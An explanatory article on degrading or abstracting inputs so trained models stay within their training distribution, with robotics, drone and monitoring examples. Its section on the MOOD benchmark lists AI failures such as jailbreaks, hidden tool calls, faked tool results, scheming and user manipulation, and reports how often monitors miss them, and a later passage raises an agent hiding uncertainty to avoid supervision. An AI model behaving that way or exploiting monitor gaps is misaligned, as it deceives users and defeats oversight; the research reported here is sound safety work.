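# Deliberately degrading inputs to keep a model inside its training distribution

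## What it means to degrade an input, and why anyone would

Input degradation means deliberately removing, coarsening or rewriting part of an input before a trained model uses it. People do this to make an unfamiliar input look more like the ones the model learned from, since a model is reliable mainly on those. For example, in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a drone controller in simulation to fly a flip from camera images. Its success rate fell from 80% to zero when they changed the background pictures, which are irrelevant to the maneuver. A version that received only the movements of distinctive points in the image succeeded every time.

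Some newer models have largely got over that particular weakness. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten robot models of the vision-language-action type, which take camera images and a written instruction and put out arm movements. They used simulated manipulation tasks and altered one aspect of the situation at a time. A year later *RoboSeed* (2026) reported results for a newer model, ABot-M0, under the same alterations. Here are the success rates for ABot-M0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger models of 2025:

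| Model | Standard tasks | New backgrounds | Moved camera | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 94.1% | 65.7% | 60.8% |

A new background lowers either model's score by less than five points (though WorldVLA, the worst of the ten on this test, fell from 79.1% to 14.5%). A moved camera or a new starting pose lowers it far more. It is fairly easy to degrade an input by deleting the background, but a camera angle is harder to remove because moving the camera changes the whole picture, including the part that shows where the target object is. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at medium severity and 50.9% at the highest. Some of these changes, such as running the control loop at the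 wrong rate, don't affect the camera image, so deleting parts of the image could not undo them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs that developers trained it on, with their frequencies. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels in training and those in deployment, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the training distribution. This is a matter of degree. A photograph slightly darker than any in the training set probably won't hurt the model's performance, but a cartoon may well do so if the model learned only from photographs. With pictures, one can at least identify what is new, such as the lighting or the angle, but there is no agreed way to do that for long conversations with a language model.

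Write X for the input and Y for the correct output, or label. Under *covariate shift* the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same: p(X) changes and p(Y | X) does not. The cartoons are an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, where a classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort drawings of them. Under *label shift* the labels change in frequency while the inputs that go with each label look as they did before: p(Y) changes and p(X | Y) does not. (Some papers, *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) among them, call this prior probability shift.)

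Degrading inputs is a response to covariate shift, and it doesn't help when only the base rate changes. Suppose a finding on a scan is ten times more common in sick people than in healthy ones. If half the patients in the training data were sick, a patient with the finding has a 91% chance of disease. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is sick, the chance is about 9%. The scans look the same in both places, so altering them would achieve nothing. The remedy is to adjust the model's output to the new base rate. Degrading inputs also doesn't help with *concept shift*, where the meaning of the label itself changes, as the name for a soft drink does from one part of the United States to another.

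### Why low training error guarantees so little

Training minimises the average error over the training data, so a model can have a low average error and still fail on rare inputs. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows a road at night, and the model gets every one of those wrong. That adds only a tenth of a percentage point to its error, and a test set held back from the same data would show about the same increase. If the model is then used in a car that drives at night half the time, it will be wrong at least half the time. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) points out that learning theory gives only statistical guarantees, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. He adds that if deployment concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly, the error there can be arbitrarily large.

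A standard correction for covariate shift is to weight each training example by how much more likely it is in deployment than in training. The night-time images above would count 500 times each. But as Dive into Deep Learning points out, this fails when deployment contains inputs that had no chance of occurring in training, because computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. One can then collect new data, decline the input, or change it into one from a region the training data covers.

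### Redaction, abstraction and projection

*Redaction* deletes or masks part of an input. As a diagnostic test on several robot models, Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black frame and kept the picture from the camera on the robot's wrist. Success rates were between 43% and 67%, against nearly zero when both pictures were black. The missing view must explain some of the loss, but the black frame itself may also contribute, since it presumably never appeared in training. This is a general problem with redaction, because a gap in the input can be as unfamiliar to the model as the content that was removed.

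*Abstraction* replaces raw data with a simpler description. A depth map, for example, records the distance to each point in a scene but not its colour, so a white wall and a mural look the same. Language can be simplified in a similar way. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model in which a planner handles the user's instruction, so unusual phrasing never reaches the component that moves the arm. Rewording the instructions did not reduce this model's performance. It still had trouble when objects were in positions unlike those in training, as one would expect, because simplifying the wording doesn't change where the objects are.

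*Projection* replaces an unfamiliar input with a similar one that looks like training data. In *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) give the example of a driving model trained only on city streets that encounters a country road. If the country road were replaced with a city street of the same layout, the model could steer correctly, and the same steering would work on the real road. They also describe how projection could cause a crash, if a foreign sign that means stop is replaced with the nearest familiar sign and that sign means go. They propose generating several familiar candidates and treating disagreement among the resulting predictions as a reason for caution, which helps only if the predictions do disagree.

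### What should survive the transformation

The model predicts Y from a transformed version of the input X, called its *representation*, Z. Ideally Z keeps the *task-relevant information*, which is whatever in X helps predict Y, and drops the *nuisance features*, which vary between settings and aren't needed for the task. For a robot that has to avoid collisions, the colour of the ceiling is a nuisance feature. McAllister and colleagues point out that a robot trained under white ceilings might drive well under black ones, while an unfamiliar kind of obstacle should make it more careful. The ceiling and the obstacle may be equally novel, so novelty alone is a poor guide to what to remove.

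A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the correct output in training but not reliably in deployment. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars, trained partly on images from a game engine. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture. Robot models learn shortcuts too. Fei and colleagues found that several of theirs coped with distracting objects but failed when the target object moved, and concluded that the models had memorised positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks but almost never once objects change place.

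Mutual information puts a number on how much Z reveals about Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output before seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both measured in bits. If a robot has to tell whether the way ahead is blocked, and blocked and clear are equally likely, H(Y) is one bit. A sharp depth map that always settles the question carries the full bit. If a coarser map is wrong one time in ten, whichever answer it indicates, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the map carries 0.53 bits, so going from always right to right nine times in ten removes nearly half the information.

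The degraded input Z is computed from the raw input X, so it can't contain more information about the right answer Y than X does (I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)), however much detail a projected image contains. Degrading can therefore help only when the model handles the raw input badly, and only if that mishandling hurts performance more than the lost information would.

Mutual information also depends on the distribution it is measured on. The roadside texture was highly informative in the game engine's images but nearly worthless on real roads. Measuring mutual information on training data alone therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from a feature worth keeping. Telling them apart requires data from more than one setting, or knowledge of how the feature arises.

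Finally, removing a relevant feature can turn a harmless shift into a harmful one. Suppose a model predicts stopping distance from a car's speed and the wetness of the road, and someone removes wetness because wet roads were rare in training. Stopping distance depends on speed and wetness in the same way everywhere, but its relation to speed alone differs between dry and rainy regions. Covariate shift in the full input X has become concept shift in the degraded input Z, and the model can't detect the change.

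Degradation has to be judged on two separate qualities. *Stability* is how often different versions of one input end up as the same degraded form, and *fidelity* is how well the task can still be done from that form. Stability alone is easy to achieve by replacing every input with a blank. Even without degradation, OpenVLA-OFT comes close to ignoring its instructions on one group of tasks, where Fei and colleagues found that its success hardly changed when they left the instruction empty. When they asked for tomato sauce in a task where the model had learned to pick up alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and in such cases the models tended to keep fetching the original object. In a test that only reworded the instructions, much of this insensitivity would have counted as robustness.

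### The conditions a system is approved for

Long before they worked with learned models, safety engineers dealt with unfamiliar conditions by writing down an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation, and lists typical conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. According to guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must drive safely inside the stated conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. If the developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, they may have to narrow the ODD.

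The draft of the first global rules for fully automated driving required manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic of the operational design domain (ODD) (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A UN forum adopted the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

European aviation guidance gives the learned component an ODD of its own, separate from the operating conditions of the system around it, and developers use this ODD to manage the component's data (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*). A transformation placed in front of the component can exploit that separation by letting the system work in a wide range of conditions while the component receives a narrower range of inputs. This makes it harder to meet the obligation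 to detect when conditions no longer hold. The component's inputs look ordinary even when something outside has changed, so the check has to use the raw input.

### Reasons for degrading inputs

Most people who degrade inputs want ordinary reliability. They want the model to keep working without retraining when a hospital changes its scanner or a warehouse repaints its walls.

Others degrade inputs because they expect someone to manipulate them. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords. If the lender withholds footwear from the model, applicants can no longer gain by changing their shoes, but they can still adapt to whatever the model does receive.

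In robotics, the usual reason to degrade inputs is to help a model trained in simulation work in the real world. Training in simulation is cheap and safe, but simulated images never quite match real ones. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) reports, on both theoretical and experimental grounds, that a controller transfers more easily from simulation to reality with abstracted sensor data than with raw data.

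The alignment concern is that a model may behave well only in situations similar to those its developers trained and checked it in. A language model that is honest and helpful in ordinary conversations could act differently when it has to make a new kind of decision. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain (ODD) outside narrow applications, so there is no agreed limit beyond which it should stop operating. Possible responses include making the model's inputs look ordinary and using a monitor to flag unfamiliar conversations. The case for degrading inputs is weakest when the stakes are new as well as the setting, because a good decision may then depend on the unfamiliar part of the input.

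## Deciding whether to degrade an input, flag it, or change the model

Degrading an unfamiliar input is one of four ways to deal with it. A system can instead *defer* when it detects such an input, either by passing the decision to a person or by falling back on an action known to be safe. In *test-time adaptation*, the system adjusts the model during deployment using the new inputs. Developers can also retrain the model on broader data.

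| Option | What it needs | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade the input | Knowledge of which part is a nuisance or a shortcut, and a way to remove it that spares the rest | The unfamiliar part is predictable and irrelevant to the task |
| Flag it and defer | A detector that picks up the right kind of novelty, and a person or a safe fallback | Mistakes are expensive, unfamiliar inputs are rare and a delay is tolerable |
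| Adapt the model in deployment | Access to the model's internals, and usually a run of inputs from the same new conditions | The shift is large, lasts a while and mostly affects appearance |
| Retrain on broader data | Examples from the new conditions, usually with labels | The shift is foreseeable or has already happened |

Circumstances often rule out some of these options. A company that reaches a model only through another firm's API usually can't adapt its weights, so it has to degrade inputs or defer to a person. A drone about to hit a tree can't wait for a person to answer.

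### A core feature and a shortcut

Suppose a model must answer yes or no using two yes-or-no features. A core feature C matches the correct label 80% of the time everywhere. A shortcut S matches it 90% of the time in training but only 20% after a shift. The two labels are equally common, and C and S are independent given the label, so whether C is right in a particular case has no bearing on whether S is.

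When C and S disagree in training, S is right 69% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for C). The best predictor on the training data therefore always follows S. It scores 90% in training and 20% after the shift. A predictor without S follows C and scores 80% in both. If a share q of the cases in deployment are shifted, the two predictors do equally well when

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8

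which gives q = 1/7. Stripping S pays once more than one case in seven is shifted.

Few transformations remove only what they are meant to. If stripping S also blurs C, so that C matches the label only 65% of the time, the break-even share rises to 0.25/0.7, or about 36%. The break-even share also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a mistake on a shifted case is three times as bad as one on an ordinary case, removing S cleanly is worthwhile once one case in 19 is shifted.

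Retraining could solve the same problem without removing anything. If more than a seventh of the training cases were shifted, S would match the label less often than C, and the best predictor would follow C. It would score 80%, the same as clean removal and 15 points better than removal that blurs C. But the developers would need enough examples of the shift, so they must have foreseen or already encountered it.

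The example also assumes that someone knows which features are stable. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note that methods that restrict a model to stable features often do worse on realistic benchmarks than plain training on all features. The available data are usually not enough to identify the stable features, and those features may predict the label only weakly.

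A few labelled examples from the new setting can help with this decision. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed to pick the best of several candidate models is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the gap in their errors. This assumes plenty of original training data and a limited shift in the inputs. Halving the gap doubles the number of labels needed, and no method can reliably work with far fewer. In the example above, the gap after a complete shift is 60 points, so a few dozen labelled cases would show that S had failed. Close to the break-even share, it would take a great many, but a wrong choice there would add little error.

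### Why discarding information can help

The rule that I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) is called the *data-processing inequality*. It holds even if the transformation is partly random, as long as the transformation has no separate access to Y. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a version for two-class problems, in which the best possible classifier working from X makes no more errors than the best one working from Z. Intuitively, anyone who has X can compute Z, so any strategy that works with Z is also available with X.

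Real models fall short of the best possible classifier. After the shift in the example, someone who knew that S matched the label only 20% of the time could predict the opposite of S and be right 80% of the time. S therefore carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, exactly as much as C. Removing S destroys that information but still helps, because the trained model treats S as agreeing with the label.

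Degrading can even help without any distribution shift, if training data are limited. Turgeman and Tirer study two classes of points scattered around two centres in a space of d dimensions. Their classifier estimates each centre by averaging N training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. They then reduce the data to k dimensions, keeping the direction that separates the centres. The discarded dimensions carry nothing about the class, but they do add noise to the estimated centres. The error rate before the reduction is approximately

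Q( √r / √(1 + (1 + d/2r)/N + d/(4rN²)) )

where r measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. After the reduction, k replaces d. With r = 2.25, d = 2,000 and k = 1,000, the formula gives these error rates:

| Training examples per class | Raw data | Reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
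| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The benefit shrinks as the amount of training data grows. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern when they removed noise from small photographs before classifying them. The relative improvement first rose with the number of training images, then fell. Scarce data is therefore a weaker reason to degrade inputs when the training set is enormous, though a model trained on that much data may still make errors if it relies on a shortcut and the inputs shift.

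In these experiments the classifier learned from processed data. Turgeman and Tirer consider it obvious that an already trained classifier facing a distribution shift should benefit from processing that narrows the gap between test and training data. The benefit is less obvious if the processing also removes what distinguishes the classes, as the blurring of C illustrates.

However, removing a spurious feature can also lower accuracy, even in a balanced dataset where the feature occurs equally often with each label. Khani and Liang (2020) found this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, which analysed models with more adjustable parameters than their training data can determine. They also found that removal can make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. In the example, the model might use some third feature instead of C after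 S is stripped. Anyone who strips a shortcut should therefore check what the model uses in its place.

### Training on degraded inputs, or degrading only in deployment

The 80% score without S depends on the model falling back on C. A model trained on inputs without S has to use C because it has nothing else, but a frozen model that first encounters missing S in deployment might not. If it had learned only to copy S, blanking out S would leave it guessing.

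Image classifiers have trouble when parts of an image are missing. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. It classified a flatworm with randomly placed black patches as a crossword puzzle. Once a quarter of an image was black, its answers had little to do with what was still visible. In a medical example, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a classifier changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" after they masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan and left the tumor visible.

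The colour of a mask can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), a network often misclassified the prairie grouse as the black grouse when the mask was black. Networks trained on images with grey patches performed well when large parts of the image were grey.

Training the model on inputs with gaps is the most direct remedy. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, and its predictions then changed much less often when patches were missing. They also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. It largely kept its original predictions without retraining.

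Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction for frozen models that takes less compute than retraining. They fit a linear adjustment to the model's output scores so that its answer on a masked input comes closer to its answer on the complete one. This often reduced the skew towards particular classes more than retraining did. It requires access to the output scores and pairs of complete and masked inputs. Because the correction targets the model's answer on the complete input, it also reproduces any errors in that answer.

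*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) describes a system that uses the same degradation in training and deployment. It classifies cars into 196 categories when foliage, smoke or rubble hides part of the picture. A detector compares the image with clean reference pictures and marks whatever looks out of place, and the system paints those regions grey. It then chooses a classifier based on how much of the image seems hidden. Each classifier in the pool was trained on images with up to a certain amount of grey.

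On a measure that summarises accuracy across all levels of occlusion, the system scored 18.5 points higher than a model trained directly on pictures with vegetation in the way, and 23.7 points higher than one trained on clear pictures. These figures are for the whole system, so the gain can't all be attributed to the grey paint. Gijzen and colleagues found that no single classifier was best at every level of occlusion, so they kept a pool. The obstructions were artificial, and the detector became much less accurate when they covered 80% of the image. The system may then paint over some of the car or leave some of the rubble unpainted.

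Someone who controls training should normally apply the same transformation during training as in deployment. Degrading inputs only in deployment makes sense when the model is frozen or when nobody knows in advance what will need to be removed, and it is easy to undo. Before relying on it, it is worth degrading some ordinary inputs with known answers, because any loss of accuracy on those comes from the transformation rather than from distribution shift.

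### How well unfamiliar conversations can be detected

Deferring depends on noticing that an input is unfamiliar. This is hard to test with commercial language models, because their developers train them on vast collections of known safety failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got round the problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), then tests the monitors on seven kinds of failure that the dataset excludes:

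- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training
- pretending that a tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded
- hiding tool calls from the user
- insecure code
- scheming
- extreme sycophancy
- attempts to control the user

The basic monitor is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with detectors that measure how unusual the conversation is. One uses *perplexity*, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict. Another uses the *Mahalanobis distance*. For a conversation that produces internal activations a, this is

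√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on safe training conversations. A deviation counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. The combined monitor adds a weighted unfamiliarity score to the guard model's score, and its designers set the weight without using any of the unfamiliar failures.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations that it flagged. As a test of false alarms, they took safe conversations of the familiar kind and translated them by machine into Swahili. These are the results for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open-weight model:

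| Monitor | Average recall on the seven unseen failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The guard model alone caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, so most of its weakness comes from unfamiliar inputs. Adding both detectors raised recall on jailbreaks from 46% to 70%, but recall stayed below 1% on insecure code and below 3% on both kinds of deception about tools. Even the best combination missed more than half of the unseen failures on average. Still, detectors improve results with little extra compute. A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus a detector did at least as well as one about 20 times larger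 without a detector.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs can create a lot of unnecessary review. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance, for example, would have sent almost every harmless Swahili conversation for review. Adding 20 examples to the detector's reference data nearly solved the problem, but someone first had to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations were harmless. Every other unfamiliar language or format might need the same work. Input degradation is well suited to harmless variation like this, provided the detector still receives the original input.

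Feng and colleagues also tested whether broader training data would make detectors unnecessary. They trained a guard model on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they pooled everything that separate models caught when each had seen only one of the six. Training on all six did much better when the held-out failure was hidden tool calls or scheming, but about the same for most of the others. So more varied data can help with unseen failures, but not dependably.

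### Adapting the model while it runs

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what a system can adapt at test time: normalization layers, prompts, small add-on modules called adapters, the inputs or all of the model's weights. Adapting the inputs overlaps with input degradation. The other options leave the input as it is and adapt the model to it.

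In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) compared three methods of adapting a model at test time. They used small photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity, and measured each of the 75 conditions separately. All three methods work on the network's *batch normalization* layers, which rescale its internal signals using an average and a spread recorded in training. BN-Adapt recalculates those two statistics from the current batch of images. TENT does the same and also adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. EATA resembles TENT but ignores images that the model is too uncertain about or that resemble ones it has already used.

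Average accuracy rose by 12.2 points with BN-Adapt, 13.3 with TENT and 12.3 with EATA. The gains were largest where the original model was least accurate. TENT raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 56.5% to 81.4% at the highest. In the hardest condition, the most severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27% to 67%.

Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes in appearance, such as slight fog or brightness, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small; TENT lost 1.1 points at the mildest change in brightness. Adapting by default therefore seems likely to help on this set of images, and more so if the system can recognise mild shifts and leave the model unchanged.

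Batches matter because a single odd image gives a poor estimate of the new conditions. The main experiment used batches of 200 images, all with the same corruption. In a smaller test, BN-Adapt and EATA improved steadily as batches grew from 32 to 512 images, while TENT was best at 128. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran the methods through 256 batches without resetting the model and saw no collapse in accuracy. But they used only one dataset and one model, and didn't test streams that switch abruptly between corruptions.

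Shortcuts are harder to handle because this kind of adaptation uses no labels. In the example with C and S, the two features disagree in 26% of training cases and 68% of shifted ones, so unlabelled data would show that something had changed. But the data would be exactly the same if S had stayed 90% accurate and C had fallen to 27.5%, so no one could tell from the inputs which feature had failed. Making the model more confident would only strengthen its reliance on S.

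### The case for caution, and what it costs

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut uses this kind of ambiguity to argue that an AI system should recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the data, but no training set covers every situation, and the world keeps changing. People also can't check every action of every system, because there are too many systems and people are too slow. Plaut therefore wants the agent to ask for help when it is uncertain, and to do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives.

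Redacting the vase would be the wrong solution here. The robot would see a familiar surface and carry on, and it might knock the vase over.

Some evidence suggests that agents can be made more cautious with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents that they could quit a task, and listed circumstances in which they must, such as when they couldn't rule out negative consequences. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks involving tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores. The researchers didn't compare these instructions with a prompt that merely urged safety, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement.

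Knowing when to ask an expert for help is harder. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when the designers put it elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues let the agent hand control to an expert. Two established kinds of OOD detector did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. Asking when the agent had no clearly preferred action worked better. Asking with a fixed probability at every step also worked better, because an agent that spends a long time on a level has more chances to ask and has probably missed the coin. Asking at random steps wouldn't help if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate damage.

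If one of two unknown actions leads to permanent failure and an agent can learn only by trying them, no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with access to a mentor can perform nearly as well as the mentor over time while asking for help less and less often. They also prove a related result for an agent without a mentor, which tries its learned behaviour in situations close to familiar ones and abstains in those further away. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and that what works in one situation mostly carries over to similar ones. The detectors' poor results in CoinRun suggest that the first assumption is hard to meet.

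In the C and S example, suppose a system refers a case to a person whenever C and S disagree, and the person is always right. On ordinary cases, it refers 26% and gets 2% wrong, compared with 10% wrong for a model that follows S. Referring is worthwhile if a referral costs less than about 31% of what a mistake costs. After the shift, the system refers 68% of cases and still gets 16% wrong, because C and S are sometimes wrong together. If someone already knows that S is a shortcut and can remove it cleanly, the model would get 20% wrong with no referrals, so referring is better only if a referral costs less than about 6% of what a mistake costs.

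Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents, but argues that in high-stakes settings people shouldn't deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise. Another objection is that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut answers that asking for help should be part of training, where the agent can learn to be uncertain about its true objective and so have a reason to ask. A separate monitor like MOOD's doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it would have to catch far more unseen failures before anyone could rely on it alone.

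## Re-expressing measurements by hand so that they vary less

Engineers who know how deployment will differ from training can sometimes choose a measurement that the difference hardly affects. The colours in a drone's camera image depend on the lighting and the wallpaper, but the path that a table corner traces across the image depends mostly on how the drone moves. Replacing the image with such paths is a form of abstraction, which engineers usually apply in both training and deployment.

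Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, set out a procedure for climate models that would suit many other subjects. In outline:

1. List what will vary between training and deployment.
2. Use knowledge of the subject to find a quantity that carries the task-relevant information and should vary less.
3. Compare the distributions of this quantity under the two sets of conditions. This takes some inputs from the new conditions, or a simulation of them, but no labels.
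4. Train one cheap model on the raw input and another on the new quantity, and test both under the new conditions.
5. If the new quantity helps, train the full model on it.

A constant would pass step 3 perfectly and be useless, which is why step 4 matters.

### Flying by moving points

Kaufmann and colleagues wanted a small drone to fly loops, barrel rolls and a backward loop called the Matty Flip, with accelerations of up to three times gravity. Mistakes at those speeds can destroy a drone, so they did all the training in simulation. A conventional controller, given the simulated drone's exact position and speed, demonstrated each maneuver. A neural network learned to issue the same commands from sensor readings and the planned route.

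Standard vision software finds corners in each camera frame and follows them from one frame to the next. The network receives 40 of these points at a time, with five numbers for each: two for its position in the image, two for its movement since an earlier frame, and one for how long the software has followed it. These numbers leave out brightness and colour but still show how the drone is moving, except for the scale. Flying one metre past some furniture produces the same tracks as flying two metres past furniture twice as large and twice as far away, so the scale comes from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

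A version that received whole images failed with new background pictures, but the version that received tracks did not. Even on the training background, the image version strayed an average of 90 cm from the route during the flip, compared with 53 cm for the version with tracks.

The study also reports what happens when some inputs are missing altogether. These are success rates in simulation, where the long sequence combines all three maneuvers:

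| What the controller received | Matty Flip | Long sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | 15% | 0% |
| Route and tracks | 20% | 0% |
| Route and inertial data | 100% | 85% |
| Route, inertial data and tracks | 100% | 95% |

A controller with no camera flew the flip every time. The image-based controller had the same inertial data and route, which were enough for the task, but unfamiliar images ruined its performance on new backgrounds. Deleting the camera input would have solved most of the problem. The tracks helped mainly on long flights, where a drone that relies on inertial data alone gradually drifts off course. On the real drone, the controllers with and without tracks both flew every loop and every flip, and the tracks raised success on barrel rolls from nine runs in ten to ten in ten. Anyone who designs an abstraction should also test deleting the input, which is simpler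 and may do nearly as well.

### A proof that promises too much

Kaufmann and colleagues also give a formal argument for abstraction. Let J be the expected cost of a flight, which grows as the drone strays from its route. The same policy π has cost J(π_r) with real observations and J(π_s) with simulated ones. Their Lemma 1, which ignores differences in motors and other hardware, is

J(π_r) − J(π_s) ≤ C · K · E[W(M, L)]

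Here M and L are the distributions of real and simulated observations for the same state of the drone, and E averages over the states the drone visits in reality. K limits how sharply the policy's commands can change when its observation changes, and C relates differences in commands to differences in cost. A smooth policy therefore loses little performance if real observations resemble simulated ones.

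W is the *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, it is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other:

W(M, L) = inf E[d(o_r, o_s)]

where d is the distance between a real observation o_r and a simulated one o_s, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing the two distributions. For single numbers, the best pairing matches them in order of size. Suppose a simulator gives distance readings of 1, 2 and 3 metres where the real sensor gives 2, 3 and 7. The differences are 1, 1 and 4, so W is 2 metres. If the policy's command changes by at most half a unit per metre, the real and simulated commands differ by at most one unit on average.

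According to Lemma 2, a policy acting on abstracted observations has a smaller gap between simulation and reality than a policy acting on raw ones. The proof relies on the assumption that the abstraction f brings the observations closer together, W(f(M), f(L)) ≤ W(M, L), and substitutes this into Lemma 1. But that yields at most a smaller upper bound on the gap, which doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. For example, a policy acting on images could have a bound of 10 and a gap of 2, while a policy acting on tracks has a bound of 5 and a gap of 4.

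A smaller W doesn't even guarantee a smaller bound unless C and K stay the same, and they may not, because the two policies are different functions with different inputs. If someone divides all the track coordinates by 1,000, W becomes 1,000 times smaller, but the policy has to react 1,000 times as sharply to changes in those coordinates to fly the same way, so the bound stays the same.

The assumption about W is plausible for tracks, which depend more on the shape of a scene than on its appearance. Kaufmann and colleagues give this reason for it but don't measure the distance. The assumption could fail in a real room with bare walls, where the software might find far fewer corners than in the simulator.

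A controller can have a small gap and still perform poorly. The controller that received only the planned route had no sensor readings that could differ between simulation and reality, so its W was zero, but it completed the flip 15% of the time.

A different definition of the gap would include this failure. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) defines the gap as the real-world cost of the policy learned in simulation minus the lowest cost that any policy could achieve in the real world. Its theorems concern training against the worst case in a family of simulators and don't cover abstraction. An abstracted policy would have to be compared with the best policy that uses the raw observations, because the best policy with the same abstracted inputs lacks the same information. Nobody knows the best possible policy for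 a real drone, but an expert controller with full information, like the one that gave the demonstrations, is a rough substitute.

### Whether drones still need abstraction

The experiments are stronger evidence than the lemmas, but they date from 2020. Some later systems still use hand-chosen abstractions. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a racing drone that receives a mask showing which pixels belong to a gate. The drone completed all five of its five-lap flights on each of three small real courses. Bright orange gates gave almost perfect masks, and the drone also coped with a second gate design whose masks were much worse. Gate masks are useful only where there are gates, and the paper suggests depth maps as a more general alternative.

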